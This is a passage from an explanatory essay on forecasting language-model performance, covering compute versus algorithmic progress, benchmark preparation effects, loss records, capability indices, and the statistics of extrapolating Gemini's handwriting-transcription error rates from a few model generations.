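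The compute figures for large proprietary models are also uncertain, because they are outside estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai. If GPT-4.5 had used a tenth of the estimated compute, compute's contribution would fall by 0.8 log-odds and the model would look much more efficient. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without these models, which left DeepSeek V3 as the top model, with about 80 times the compute of Llama 2 70B. Based on the scores, performance rose by 1.8 log-odds between the two, and compute contributed 1.5 of that. The main conclusion therefore does not depend on the estimates, although the exact shares do.

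The efficiency gap was even wider on a test of hard mathematics, at 186-fold. Scores on a specific skill that some developers target may therefore be harder to predict from compute than scores on a broad exam. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, so nearly all of the models they compared answered without extended reasoning, and the estimates may not apply to the models that historians now use.

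### The best score attainable

Models with equal compute get such different scores that it may be easier to predict how high the scores go than what any one model will score. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, researchers at Harvard and Stanford estimated the score that only the top 2% of post-trained models would exceed at each amount of pretraining compute. They used about 5,000 existing model evaluations and 2,400 new ones. The table gives their estimates for 10^24 FLOP.

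| Benchmark | Subject | Estimated limit |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following instructions | 83% |
| BBH | reasoning | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro | harder exam questions | 56% |
| MATH Level 5 | hard competition mathematics | 54% |
| MUSR | reasoning about long stories | 54% |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 42% |

The researchers fitted these limits to the models from one period and checked them against the next, using four periods that ended in March 2025. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MUSR, the share of newer models below the limit stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH Level 5, too many newer models exceeded the limit, and it kept rising. The limit on IFEval also moved, but less.

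An upper limit is more predictable than a single model's score because it depends on a whole group of models. Problems such as poor post-training, unsuitable data or answers in the wrong format can each lower a model's score by tens of points, but one bad model barely changes the 98th percentile. The limit rises only when several developers find something that works better at the same compute. This happened in mathematics, but more slowly or rarely on the other tests.

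Post-training also removes some of the irregularity in how scores vary with compute. Base models trained with more compute often scored lower than those trained with less, but the upper limit on scores after post-training almost always rose with compute. Base models were already close to this limit on MMLU-Pro but far below it on mathematics and instruction-following.

This stability is a weaker result than an accurate forecast of a score. An MMLU-Pro limit of 56% means that a new model with that much compute probably won't score higher, but a score of 25% would also be consistent with the limit. Even a fixed limit that ignored compute had an average error of only 3.6 points in the share of models it covered, compared with 2.2 for the curve based on compute. The checks also covered only amounts of compute found in both periods, so they tested whether the limit holds over time but not whether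 it extends to larger models.

The limit may still be a reasonable guess at how well a leading developer's newest model will perform, because such companies work hard to get the most from their compute.

The same researchers also estimated limits for models with 13 billion parameters. Between the earliest and latest models in their data, the limit rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. This is strong evidence against reading (a), that parameter count alone predicts the score. Part of the rise could come from training on more tokens, which increases compute without adding parameters.

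### Preparation for the test

Some of the differences in efficiency may come from how well a model's training prepared it for the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this from contamination, in which a model has seen the test's own questions. Training on the test task means training on similar material, such as other multiple-choice questions. This practice is legitimate and increasingly common.

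Researchers compared 56 base models. At equal compute, those trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older models. They then trained every model on the same additional material: about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, and the newer models' lead shrank to about half a point on each test.

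This alone doesn't prove that preparation caused the original lead, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried to reproduce it. They gave the extra training to only one of two copies of each older model, which produced gaps of 9 and 22 points. Training both copies on the same material then removed the gaps.

The format of the test questions had a similar effect. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, newer models had no clear lead when the researchers compared the probabilities of full answers, but they led by 11 to 12 points when the researchers listed the options and asked for a letter. When the researchers removed the lettered options from MMLU, the newer models' lead almost vanished. The newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions but did not necessarily know more.

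Equal preparation also made compute a much better predictor. Among the older models, a linear fit on the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation in MMLU scores before the extra training and 95% after training on 64,000 examples. Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models had at first seemed clearly better than Llama 2 and Pythia, whose scores were no better than chance. After the extra training, all three families followed similar curves.

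Mertens and colleagues found differences between developers, but they did not give the models equal preparation. A company that seems to use compute efficiently may simply have trained on more material resembling MMLU-Pro, which would help on similar exams but perhaps not on an unrelated task.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, later extended the result to 24 benchmarks, giving 61 models the same training for each one. On average, two benchmarks ranked a pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time before this training and about 88% after it. (These percentages are calculated from average rank correlations of 0.52 and 0.76, ignoring ties.) The share of the variation in scores explained by the leading component rose from 70% to 86%, and models' scores on that component tended to rise with their compute. Some of the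 separate abilities that Ruan and colleagues identified may therefore reflect differences in how models were prepared for the tests.

Zhang and colleagues also measured loss by testing how well each base model predicted text from 2025, which it could not have seen in training. The models' rankings on this measure closely matched their benchmark rankings after equal preparation, with an average correlation of 0.78. Loss may thus be a better guide to what a model could learn to do than to what it does when a user first tries it.

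Some differences between models remain after equal preparation. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, studied mathematics models built on Qwen2.5-Math. They prepared each model with one solved example, then had it practice on the test questions without the answers, rewarding it for agreeing with its own most common answer. In published scores, the fine-tuned versions of the larger model averaged 27 points above their base model. After equal preparation the gap almost disappeared, but a version trained on the outputs of the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 kept a consistent lead.

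Equal preparation would also be a useful test for handwriting, since Humphries believes Google targeted it. It could show how much of Gemini's lead comes from practice with old documents and how much from general ability. But Zhang and colleagues note that some companies make it hard for outsiders to fine-tune their models. A historian normally uses a commercial model without fine-tuning it, so any difference in preparation directly affects the transcription errors.

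## What changes between one generation and the next

A new generation of models can differ from the last in its parameters, training data, algorithms, post-training and the amount of computation it uses to answer. A forecaster can use reading (c), on which each generation brings a regular gain, without knowing which of these changes produced the earlier gains, but still needs some reason to expect the gains to continue. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published internal records that help separate the causes.

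### OpenAI's loss record

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the losses of OpenAI's base models going back to GPT-3.5. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a model to predict a very large body of data. He therefore proposes loss as a common measure for comparing developers and setting safety limits.

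OpenAI measured loss on a fixed sample of its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. It had already evaluated GPT-4.5 this way to avoid the contamination that affects public tests, according to a Weights & Biases article on that model's training.

The table gives the log-perplexity levels Pachocki mentions, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Log-perplexity is the same quantity as loss. The middle column converts it to a typical probability that the model assigns to the right token.

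| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Model or ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| below 0.8 | above 45% | recent models |
| 0.76 | 47% | a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | further "transformative capabilities", which Pachocki expects |

The increase from 37% to 47% applies to every token, so it compounds. Over a typical 20-token stretch of this code, the model with a loss of 0.76 gives the correct text about 100 times the probability that GPT-3.5 does (e^(0.23 × 20)).

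Pachocki matched abilities to these levels after the models existed. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), objects that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The expectation for 0.68–0.70 has the same weakness, because it includes no task that anyone could check.

Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower the loss. The loss therefore does not reflect any improvement a model gets from reasoning at length. OpenAI also acknowledges that the held-out dataset is small.

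Mowshowitz also raises a concern about the tokenizer, which OpenAI changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose a passage of code takes 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and 900 under the new one, and GPT-4's loss on it is 0.91 per token. A model that uses the new tokenizer and gives the passage the same probability would have a loss of 910/900, or 1.01. That model would look worse than GPT-3.5 even though it predicts the code as well as GPT-4. It is unclear whether OpenAI corrected for this. If it did not, and the new tokenizer uses fewer tokens, the record understates progress after GPT-4.

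The chart also plots loss against date. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) would like to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without compute or parameter counts, we can't use the record to test readings (a) and (b), which concern size and compute. It can only show whether loss has fallen steadily from one release to the next.

### A common scale for ability

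No single benchmark suits every generation of models, which makes it hard to compare loss with ability across them. GPT-3.5 would fail most questions that challenge the newest models, while the newest models would get nearly full marks on a test suited to GPT-3.5. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by placing models and benchmarks on one numerical scale. Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is based on this method.

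The index uses item response theory, a technique exam designers use to compare students who sat different papers. In a standard version, each model has an ability, each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and the score follows this formula:

log-odds of score = slope × (ability − difficulty)

Suppose both benchmarks below have a slope of 1, and the easy one has a difficulty of 0.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Ability |
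|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | not tested | 1 |
| B | 95% | 50% | 3 |
| C | not tested | 73% | 4 |

Model A's score has log-odds of 1, so its ability is 1. Model B's 95% on the same benchmark puts its ability at about 3. B scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty must also be about 3, and model C's 73% on it implies an ability of about 4. A and C have no benchmark in common, but they can be compared because B has a score on both. The real calculation estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from many overlapping results.

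According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, Epoch AI sets its scoring scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One point is therefore a twentieth of the gap between those two models.

How much an extra index point raises a score depends on the task. If a task's slope is 0.1 per point, ten extra points raise a score of 50% to 73%. If the slope is 0.05, they raise it to only 62%. The index's benchmarks cover coding, mathematics, agent tasks, knowledge and writing. To forecast transcription accuracy from the index, someone would first have to estimate the slope and difficulty from transcription results.

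### Equal loss, unequal ability

Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling laws and now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to Pachocki on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, and Kaplan used OpenAI's models to show how much that can matter. The table gives his figures, as reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), with scores from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

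| Model | Log-perplexity on OpenAI's code | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three losses lie between 0.902 and 0.904, so these models probably share a base model or have very similar ones. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. That gain comes from both better post-training and more computation per answer, and we can't tell from these figures how much each contributed.

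GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was widely seen as a test of what larger pretraining could achieve. It lowered the loss and scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, but that is less than half of o3's gain. Ranking these four models by loss would have put GPT-4.5 first, but it came third. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cautions that the index scores come from different evaluation setups, so small differences between models may not mean much.

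Transcription accuracy did not track loss or index score. On Humphries's documents, Sonnet 3.7 made more character errors than Sonnet 3.5, although its loss was about the same and its index score was ten points higher.

OpenAI's reasoning models may also have improved little at transcribing handwriting. The model Humphries tested months after o3's release was no better than GPT-4o, and minimal thinking gave the best transcriptions. If a new generation improves mainly by reasoning longer, a forecast based on general ability could badly overestimate how much transcription will improve.

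### Gains at a fixed loss

Kaplan's examples involve only a few models. In November 2026 Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He measured each base model's loss on web text, code and miscellaneous data, all newer than the models' training data, and corrected for differences between tokenizers. He then fitted a formula of this form:

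ECI score = a + b × loss + c × release date

The last constant, c, is the yearly rise in scores among models whose base models have the same loss. Ivanov estimated it at 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. Over roughly the same period, the best open-weight score rose by 13.3 points a year. Scores at a fixed base loss therefore rose about 52% as fast as the best open-weight score, with an interval of 35–75%.

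Two models with equal loss released 18 months apart would differ by about 10 points, half the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A formula that predicted ability from loss alone would give the two equal-loss models the same score.

Adding the release date helps a great deal. Ivanov's formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores among the 19 models he used to fit it, though that figure doesn't measure how well it predicts the scores of new models. The release date also stands in for everything the loss leaves out, such as better reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so a forecast that uses it assumes these will keep improving at the same pace. The formula also predicts only a score on a general index, and performance on a single task can move in the opposite direction, as it did with Sonnet 3.7.

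Kaplan's examples show faster gains at a fixed loss than Ivanov's average. The 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 took about 11 months, probably because o1 and o3 introduced large-scale training for reasoning, whereas all of Ivanov's models already had it. The first use of a new method can bring a larger gain than later refinements, so the gain in a generation that introduces one is a poor predictor of the gain in the next.

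Ivanov also tested an objection to OpenAI's record. The philosopher Toby Ord had argued that measuring loss on code favors recent models, because developers now train them on more code. Ivanov got nearly the same result whether he measured loss on code, web text or other data, which suggests that using code is not a serious problem for open-weight models. He is unsure whether his estimate applies to the leading closed models.

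### Changes of pace

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score, a measure of general ability, grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before, which suggests that the gain from one generation to the next is not regular. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, driven by reasoning models. Extending the old trend in early 2024 would have predicted only slightly more than half of the improvement that followed.

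The timing also differed between companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2026) separates the index by developer and finds that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning may have caused both accelerations. Data on Anthropic's change are still sparse, but if this is right, an industry-wide trend can look smooth and still give a wrong prediction for any one company's next model.

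Loss changed pace at yet another time, in February 2026. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to 13 of OpenAI's published losses. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until then and by 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio is uncertain because there are so few models, and Radar Digital gives METR's range as four to ten times.

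Loss fell less steadily in the early years than the slower line, at 0.022 a year, suggests. It fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone, more than that rate would produce over the whole period from late 2022 to February 2026. Mowshowitz points out that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. He attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years, apart from GPT-4.5, to post-training and reasoning. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3.

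Standard scaling laws would predict that the decline in loss gradually slows, not that it speeds up sevenfold. Under the 2022 formula, a tenfold increase in compute from Chinchilla's size and data, split equally between parameters and tokens, lowers the predicted loss by about 0.072. The next tenfold increase lowers it by only 0.051. These amounts don't apply to OpenAI's code, but the pattern of shrinking reductions does. With a fixed recipe, a developer would have to increase compute faster and faster to keep loss falling at a constant rate.

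One explanation for the acceleration is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that the acceleration coincides with a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw also considers it widely known that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. In gw's account, once OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, it could apply the accumulated research and its unused computing capacity within a few months. gw does not claim to have proved this, but argues that any alternative should have to explain the acceleration better.

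New methods could also have made pretraining more efficient. If they keep arriving quickly, the line might stay steep. Pachocki thinks a rapid series of pretraining advances is conceivable as soon as 2027. Ord suspects instead that the chart's shape comes from how OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out. Knowing each model's training compute would help researchers decide between these explanations, because they could estimate how much of the fall a fixed scaling law could produce.

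The forecast depends heavily on which explanation is used. At METR's recent rate, OpenAI would need about five months to reduce loss from 0.76 to 0.70, but at the earlier rate it would need almost three years. If 2026 was mainly a catch-up, the average over the whole record may be the best guide. Loss fell from 0.99 to 0.76 in about four years, or nearly 0.06 a year, and at that rate it would reach 0.70 in about one year.

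When loss began to fall faster, general ability did not speed up by a similar amount. In a December 5 note described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggested that this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model might predict text better but gain less from writing out long reasoning, so its test scores would rise by less than expected from its loss. METR presents this as a hypothesis and says such notes receive less review than its full reports.

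### Compute or algorithms

Kaplan says that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Mertens and colleagues had credited compute with 80–90% of performance at the frontier. The two claims cover different periods and rest on different information, so they may not conflict.

| | Mertens and colleagues | Kaplan |
|---|---|---|
| Period | October 2022 to March 2025 | recent years, including 2026 |
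| Models | many developers, almost no reasoning models | mainly Claude, including reasoning models |
| Measure of progress | MMLU-Pro exam questions | loss and a general index |
| Compute figures | published data and outside estimates | Anthropic's internal records |

Kaplan's main evidence on compute is that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. He adds that public estimates of their compute have typically been too high. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who co-wrote the 2020 scaling laws paper with Kaplan, disclosed the same information that day. McCandlish said that compute tracks progress at the frontier less closely than outsiders expect, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

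According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the limit of 10^26 FLOP covers post-training as well as pretraining. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates models' compute from hardware and prices, says he had put the initial training of Claude Opus 4.x at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and now thinks that was too high. But he points out that the limit applies only to "most" models, so there may be exceptions. Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26 FLOP, in which case extra compute could still explain part of the progress among the best models. An upper limit for most models is also not enough to calculate how much each cause contributed.

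Ho and colleagues' outside estimate of algorithmic progress is about a sixfold gain in efficiency a year, which means a developer could reach the same ability a year later with about a sixth of the training compute. Their method uses benchmark scores, so better data and post-training can also count as algorithmic progress if they raise scores without using more compute.

Whether compute or algorithms contribute more depends on how fast compute grows relative to algorithmic efficiency. If compute doubles while efficiency rises sixfold, the combined gain equals that from 12 times the compute with the old algorithms. Each factor's share of the gain is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total, so algorithms contribute ln(6)/ln(12), or 72%. The table repeats the calculation for other rates.

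| Yearly growth in compute | Equivalent growth with the old recipe | Algorithms' share |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6 times | 100% |
| 2 times | 12 times | 72% |
| 6 times | 36 times | 50% |
| 10 times | 60 times | 44% |
| 200 times | 1,200 times | 25% |

Mertens and colleagues made roughly the comparison in the last row. By their estimates, GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, which Meta had released 19 months earlier. At that rate, compute grew about 200-fold a year, so it would account for most of the gain even if algorithms improved sixfold annually. A company whose compute grew slowly would get most of its gains from algorithms, as Kaplan describes. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of overall AI progress. If algorithmic efficiency improved sixfold a year, that share would correspond to compute growing between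 about 1.6 and 3.3 times a year.

However, the estimate for GPT-4.5 may be much too high. Llama 2 70B used about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, so 5,000 times as much is about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. That is more than 40 times Anthropic's limit for most of its 2026 models, several of which were far more capable than GPT-4.5. At sixfold gains per year, making up a 40-fold difference would take about two years, and surpassing GPT-4.5 as those models did would take longer.

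The scores in the study by Mertens and colleagues support the same conclusion. GPT-4.5 did about as well as their formula would predict for a model with a fortieth of its estimated compute, though its training may have used compute inefficiently. Even if its true compute was that low, compute would still account for about 1.7 of the 2.5 log-odds separating it from Llama 2 70B. The finding that compute mattered most between 2023 and early 2025 therefore seems fairly secure, but it doesn't show that compute also drove the gains of 2026.

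Splitting the credit between compute and algorithms also assumes that an algorithm helps equally at every scale, and many don't. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a mixture-of-experts design improves efficiency by 1.1 times at 10^20 FLOP and by four times at 10^25. A developer who adopted the design and scaled up together would gain more than from the two changes separately, and there is no single correct way to divide the extra gain. The design's benefit would also look smaller in small models, which makes the gain from a new recipe harder to forecast before training the large model.

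Compute also contributes to better algorithms, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Kaplan still considers it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models algorithmic progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45. In this model, doubling research compute with the same amount of labor would speed up progress by about 37%. A company could therefore use more compute to build better models without making its final training runs any larger, and the increase would not show up in the next model's parameter count or training compute.

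## How far a few model families can be extrapolated

Scores for three generations of Gemini are enough to draw a trend in transcription errors and extend it to the next model. But they give very little information about how far individual models stray from the trend, which determines how much to trust the prediction.

### A line through three generations

The strict word error rate (WER) was about 20% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 11% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.42% for Gemini 3 Pro. In *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it’s a Bitter Lesson*, Humphries writes that Gemini 1.5 got about one word in five wrong, though its published score was 18.8%.

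If the WER falls by the same percentage with each generation, its logarithm falls along a straight line. The table shows the line with the smallest sum of squared differences from the three points.

| Generation | Strict WER | Natural logarithm | Fitted line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 20% | 2.996 | 3.048 | −0.052 |
| 2 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 11% | 2.398 | 2.293 | +0.105 |
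| 3 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 4.42% | 1.486 | 1.538 | −0.052 |
| 4 (forecast) | 2.2% | | 0.784 | |

The line falls by 0.755 per generation, so each generation makes 53% fewer errors than the last. It reaches 0.784 at generation 4, which gives a forecast error rate of e^0.784, or 2.2%.

A 95% prediction interval is a range that should contain the new result 95% of the time, provided the straight line is the right model. It takes four steps to calculate:

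1. Estimate the scatter around the line. The squared differences add up to 0.0164. A line has two constants, so three points leave only one degree of freedom, or one independent piece of information about scatter. Dividing 0.0164 by 1 and taking the square root gives 0.128.
2. Work out the uncertainty of the forecast, which is 0.128 × √(1 + 1/3 + 2²/2), or 0.234. The 1 is for the new model's own scatter, the 1/3 is for uncertainty in the line's height, and the last term is for uncertainty in its slope, which matters more the further the forecast lies from the middle of the data.
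3. Multiply by a factor that depends on the degrees of freedom. With plenty of data it would be 1.96. With one degree of freedom it is 12.71, because three points can easily fall near a line by luck. The result is 2.97.
4. Add this to 0.784 and subtract it from 0.784, which gives −2.19 and 3.76, then convert back to percentages. The interval runs from 0.1% to 43%.

The forecast therefore ranges from a nearly perfect model to one twice as bad as Gemini 1.5 Pro. Even an 80% interval, from 1.1% to 4.5%, includes the possibility of no improvement. By contrast, the 50–70% gain that Humphries reports for each generation would put the next score between 1.3% and 2.2%.

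The calculation uses only three numbers, so it allows for a WER of 43%, which arguably nobody seriously expects. A forecaster who knew from other evidence that the scatter really was 0.128 could narrow the 95% interval to between 1.4% and 3.5%. But error rates rose between some Anthropic and OpenAI models, so the outside evidence doesn't support assuming so little scatter.

More generations would help quickly at first. The next table keeps the same scatter and the same central forecast of 2.2%.

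| Generations fitted | Multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.71 | 0.1% to 43% |
| 4 | 4.30 | 0.9% to 5.2% |
| 5 | 3.18 | 1.2% to 4.0% |
| 10 | 2.31 | 1.5% to 3.1% |

A narrow interval from three points can also arise by chance. The modified WER, which ignores capitals and punctuation, was 11.0%, 4% and 1.33% for the same three models. These points lie almost exactly on a line, so the forecast of 0.5% has an interval of only 0.2% to 1.1%. But Humphries has also reported 4.89%, rather than 4%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With that figure, the forecast is still 0.5%, but the interval runs from 0.005% to 53%.

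### The next result

Google's next Pro model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a strict WER of 5.59%, two and a half times the forecast. The 95% interval contains this score, but it was wide enough to contain almost any score. The modified WER was 1.91%, above the narrow interval of 0.2% to 1.1%.

If we count Gemini 3.1 Pro as a fourth generation and refit the strict scores, the estimated gain per generation drops from 53% to 38%. The estimated scatter almost triples, to 0.374, so the first estimate of scatter was much too low. The forecast for the following model is 2.6%, with an interval from 0.2% to 34%, barely better than before. Gemini 4 would be a fairer test than this arguably minor update, but its score on these documents is not public.

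### The error floor

The 2.2% forecast is also below the floor of about 3.2% suggested by Gemini 3 Pro's errors in capitals and punctuation. The straight line through the logarithms cannot include a floor, because its predicted error keeps falling toward zero.

The obvious remedy is to add a constant for the floor, as the scaling laws for loss do:

WER = floor + A × r^generation

This formula has three constants, so it passes exactly through the three points and gives no information about scatter. It also gives a floor of −13.5% and predicts a WER of −0.4% for the next model. Errors fell by 45% in the first step and 60% in the second, so the data show no sign of a floor.

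A forecaster therefore has to get the floor from somewhere else. Fixing it at 3.2% raises the forecast by more than half, from 2.2% to 3.6%, and the forecaster could not decide from the three scores whether to make this change. The adjustment is still crude, because capitals and punctuation caused more errors in the earlier models.

### Pooling different families

Adding models from other developers gives more points, but it can hide a trend that exists in every family. Suppose two families have these error rates:

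| Training compute (FLOP) | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 10% | |
| 10^25 | 5% | 20% |
| 10^26 | | 10% |

In both families, ten times the compute halves the error rate, but family B needs 100 times as much compute as family A to reach a 10% error rate. If we ignore the families and fit one line to the logarithms of all four error rates, the line is flat at 10%. It predicts 10% for a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, whereas the separate family trends predict 1.25% for A and 5% for B.

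Pooling can also exaggerate the effect of compute. If family B instead had a better recipe and error rates of 2% and 1% at 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, each family would still halve its errors with ten times the compute. But the pooled line would show a 68% reduction, partly because of the better recipe.

The solution is to give each family its own starting level but a shared slope, which recovers the correct 50% in both examples. This requires at least two models with known compute from one of the families. A new developer's first model would still be unpredictable, because nobody would know its family's starting level.

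### Scale and date rising together

Google has not disclosed the sizes of the Gemini models, so their fit uses the generation number instead of compute on the horizontal axis and assumes that every step is equally large. Humphries's series skips Gemini 2.0. If we leave a gap for it by numbering the three models 1, 3 and 4, the forecast for the next generation rises from 2.2% to 3.3%.

Knowing the compute would not be enough either, because newer models usually have more compute and better recipes. Imagine three generations with errors of 20%, 10% and 5%, trained with 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Compute could explain the whole improvement, but so could a recipe that halves errors with every release. Both explanations fit the three scores perfectly. They disagree about a fourth model that has a newer recipe but the same compute as the third:

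| Explanation of past gains | Forecast at 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|
| Compute alone | 5% |
| Compute and recipe equally | 3.5% |
| Recipe alone | 2.5% |

To separate the effect of scale from that of progress shared by the whole field, researchers need models released at about the same time with different amounts of compute. Three successive Gemini models don't allow this comparison. Mertens and colleagues had suitable data, in which models at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much compute as those at the 5th. They estimated that shared progress between the first and last periods improved scores as much as a 7.5-fold increase in compute would. Someone looking only at a plot of scores against compute would wrongly attribute that improvement to scale.

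### Selected and related results

People also pay more attention to tasks that have improved. Suppose a task's error rate either halves or stays the same with each new model generation, with equal probability. After two generations, the error rate will have halved twice on about a quarter of tasks. Anyone who looks only at those tasks will see a steady trend, but each task's error rate still has only a 50% chance of halving again in the next generation.

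Humphries and Leddy are less exposed to this problem than most, because they assembled their test documents before the big gains. But the trend Humphries describes in *Has Google Quietly Solved Two of AI's Oldest Problems?* mainly follows Google's improving models and leaves out OpenAI's later ones, which did not improve.

Even a large collection of models may contain less evidence than its size suggests. Developers train some models on the outputs of others, build many from the same base model and use much of the same public text. Such models tend to share strengths and weaknesses. If ten models' deviations from a trend have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging them is about as informative as averaging the deviations of two independent models.

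Different models make some of the same transcription errors. Humphries's *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly* describes an experiment in which Gemini 3 Pro got 139 words wrong. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 both gave the same wrong reading as Gemini 3 Pro for 33 of those words. If Flash's errors were independent of Gemini 3 Pro's, it would have misread only about four of them, given its modified word error rate of 2.58%.

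The models may share these errors for reasons other than training on one another's outputs. Some of the 33 words were on damaged parts of the page, where any reader might fail. About a third were old spellings that all three models modernized, probably because every developer trains on modern text. Whatever the cause, a second developer's model provides only partly independent evidence.

### How many models a scaling law needs

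Researchers who study scaling laws have much better data than three scores from an undisclosed series. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024) fits over 1,000 scaling laws to losses from 485 models in more than 40 families. For each family, it predicts the largest model's loss from the smaller models and compares the prediction with the actual loss late in that model's training.

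The best relative error they typically obtained was about 4%. They consider this close to the best one can expect, since retraining the same model with different random starting values can change its loss by up to 3.5%. The scaling laws clearly improved on their baseline, which assumed that the largest model would do no better than the best smaller one and was off by 18% on average.

A 4% error in loss can still matter a great deal for a task. For Chinchilla, a 4% error would be 0.08. The predicted losses of Chinchilla and Gopher differ by less than that, but their average MMLU scores differed by more than seven points. A series built for forecasting can have a smaller error, such as Marin's 0.2% for Delphi.

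Choshen and colleagues call five models "a safe bet" and say that more would make the results more robust. The models can be small. In the GPT-3, Gopher and OPT families, the four smallest were enough to predict the largest to within 10%. Adding a larger model sometimes made the forecast worse, because one unusually good or bad training run can skew the fitted curve. The researchers tried to detect such runs by testing the fit on held-out data, but this did not work. They recommend training more models of different sizes, so that no single run affects the fit too much.

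They also got better results by using losses from throughout each training run, except the earliest part, rather than only from the end. For some families, including OPT and Pythia, discarding losses from the first 10 billion tokens cut the error from more than 15% to between 4% and 10%.

The recommendation of five models is less encouraging for historians because those models come from one family, have known sizes and each provide many measurements of loss. Each Gemini generation provides only one score for each error measure, and its recipe and size are unknown.

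Borrowing from another family is possible when a new one has too few models. Choshen and colleagues took the constants that describe the effect of parameter count from earlier research, then fitted the other constants to models of a single size in the new family. From partly trained versions of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, they predicted the 7-billion-parameter model's loss to within 1%. The same approach failed badly for OPT's largest model, which has 175 billion parameters:

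| OPT model used for the fit | Times smaller than the target | Error in predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 8.7 billion parameters | 20 | 37% |
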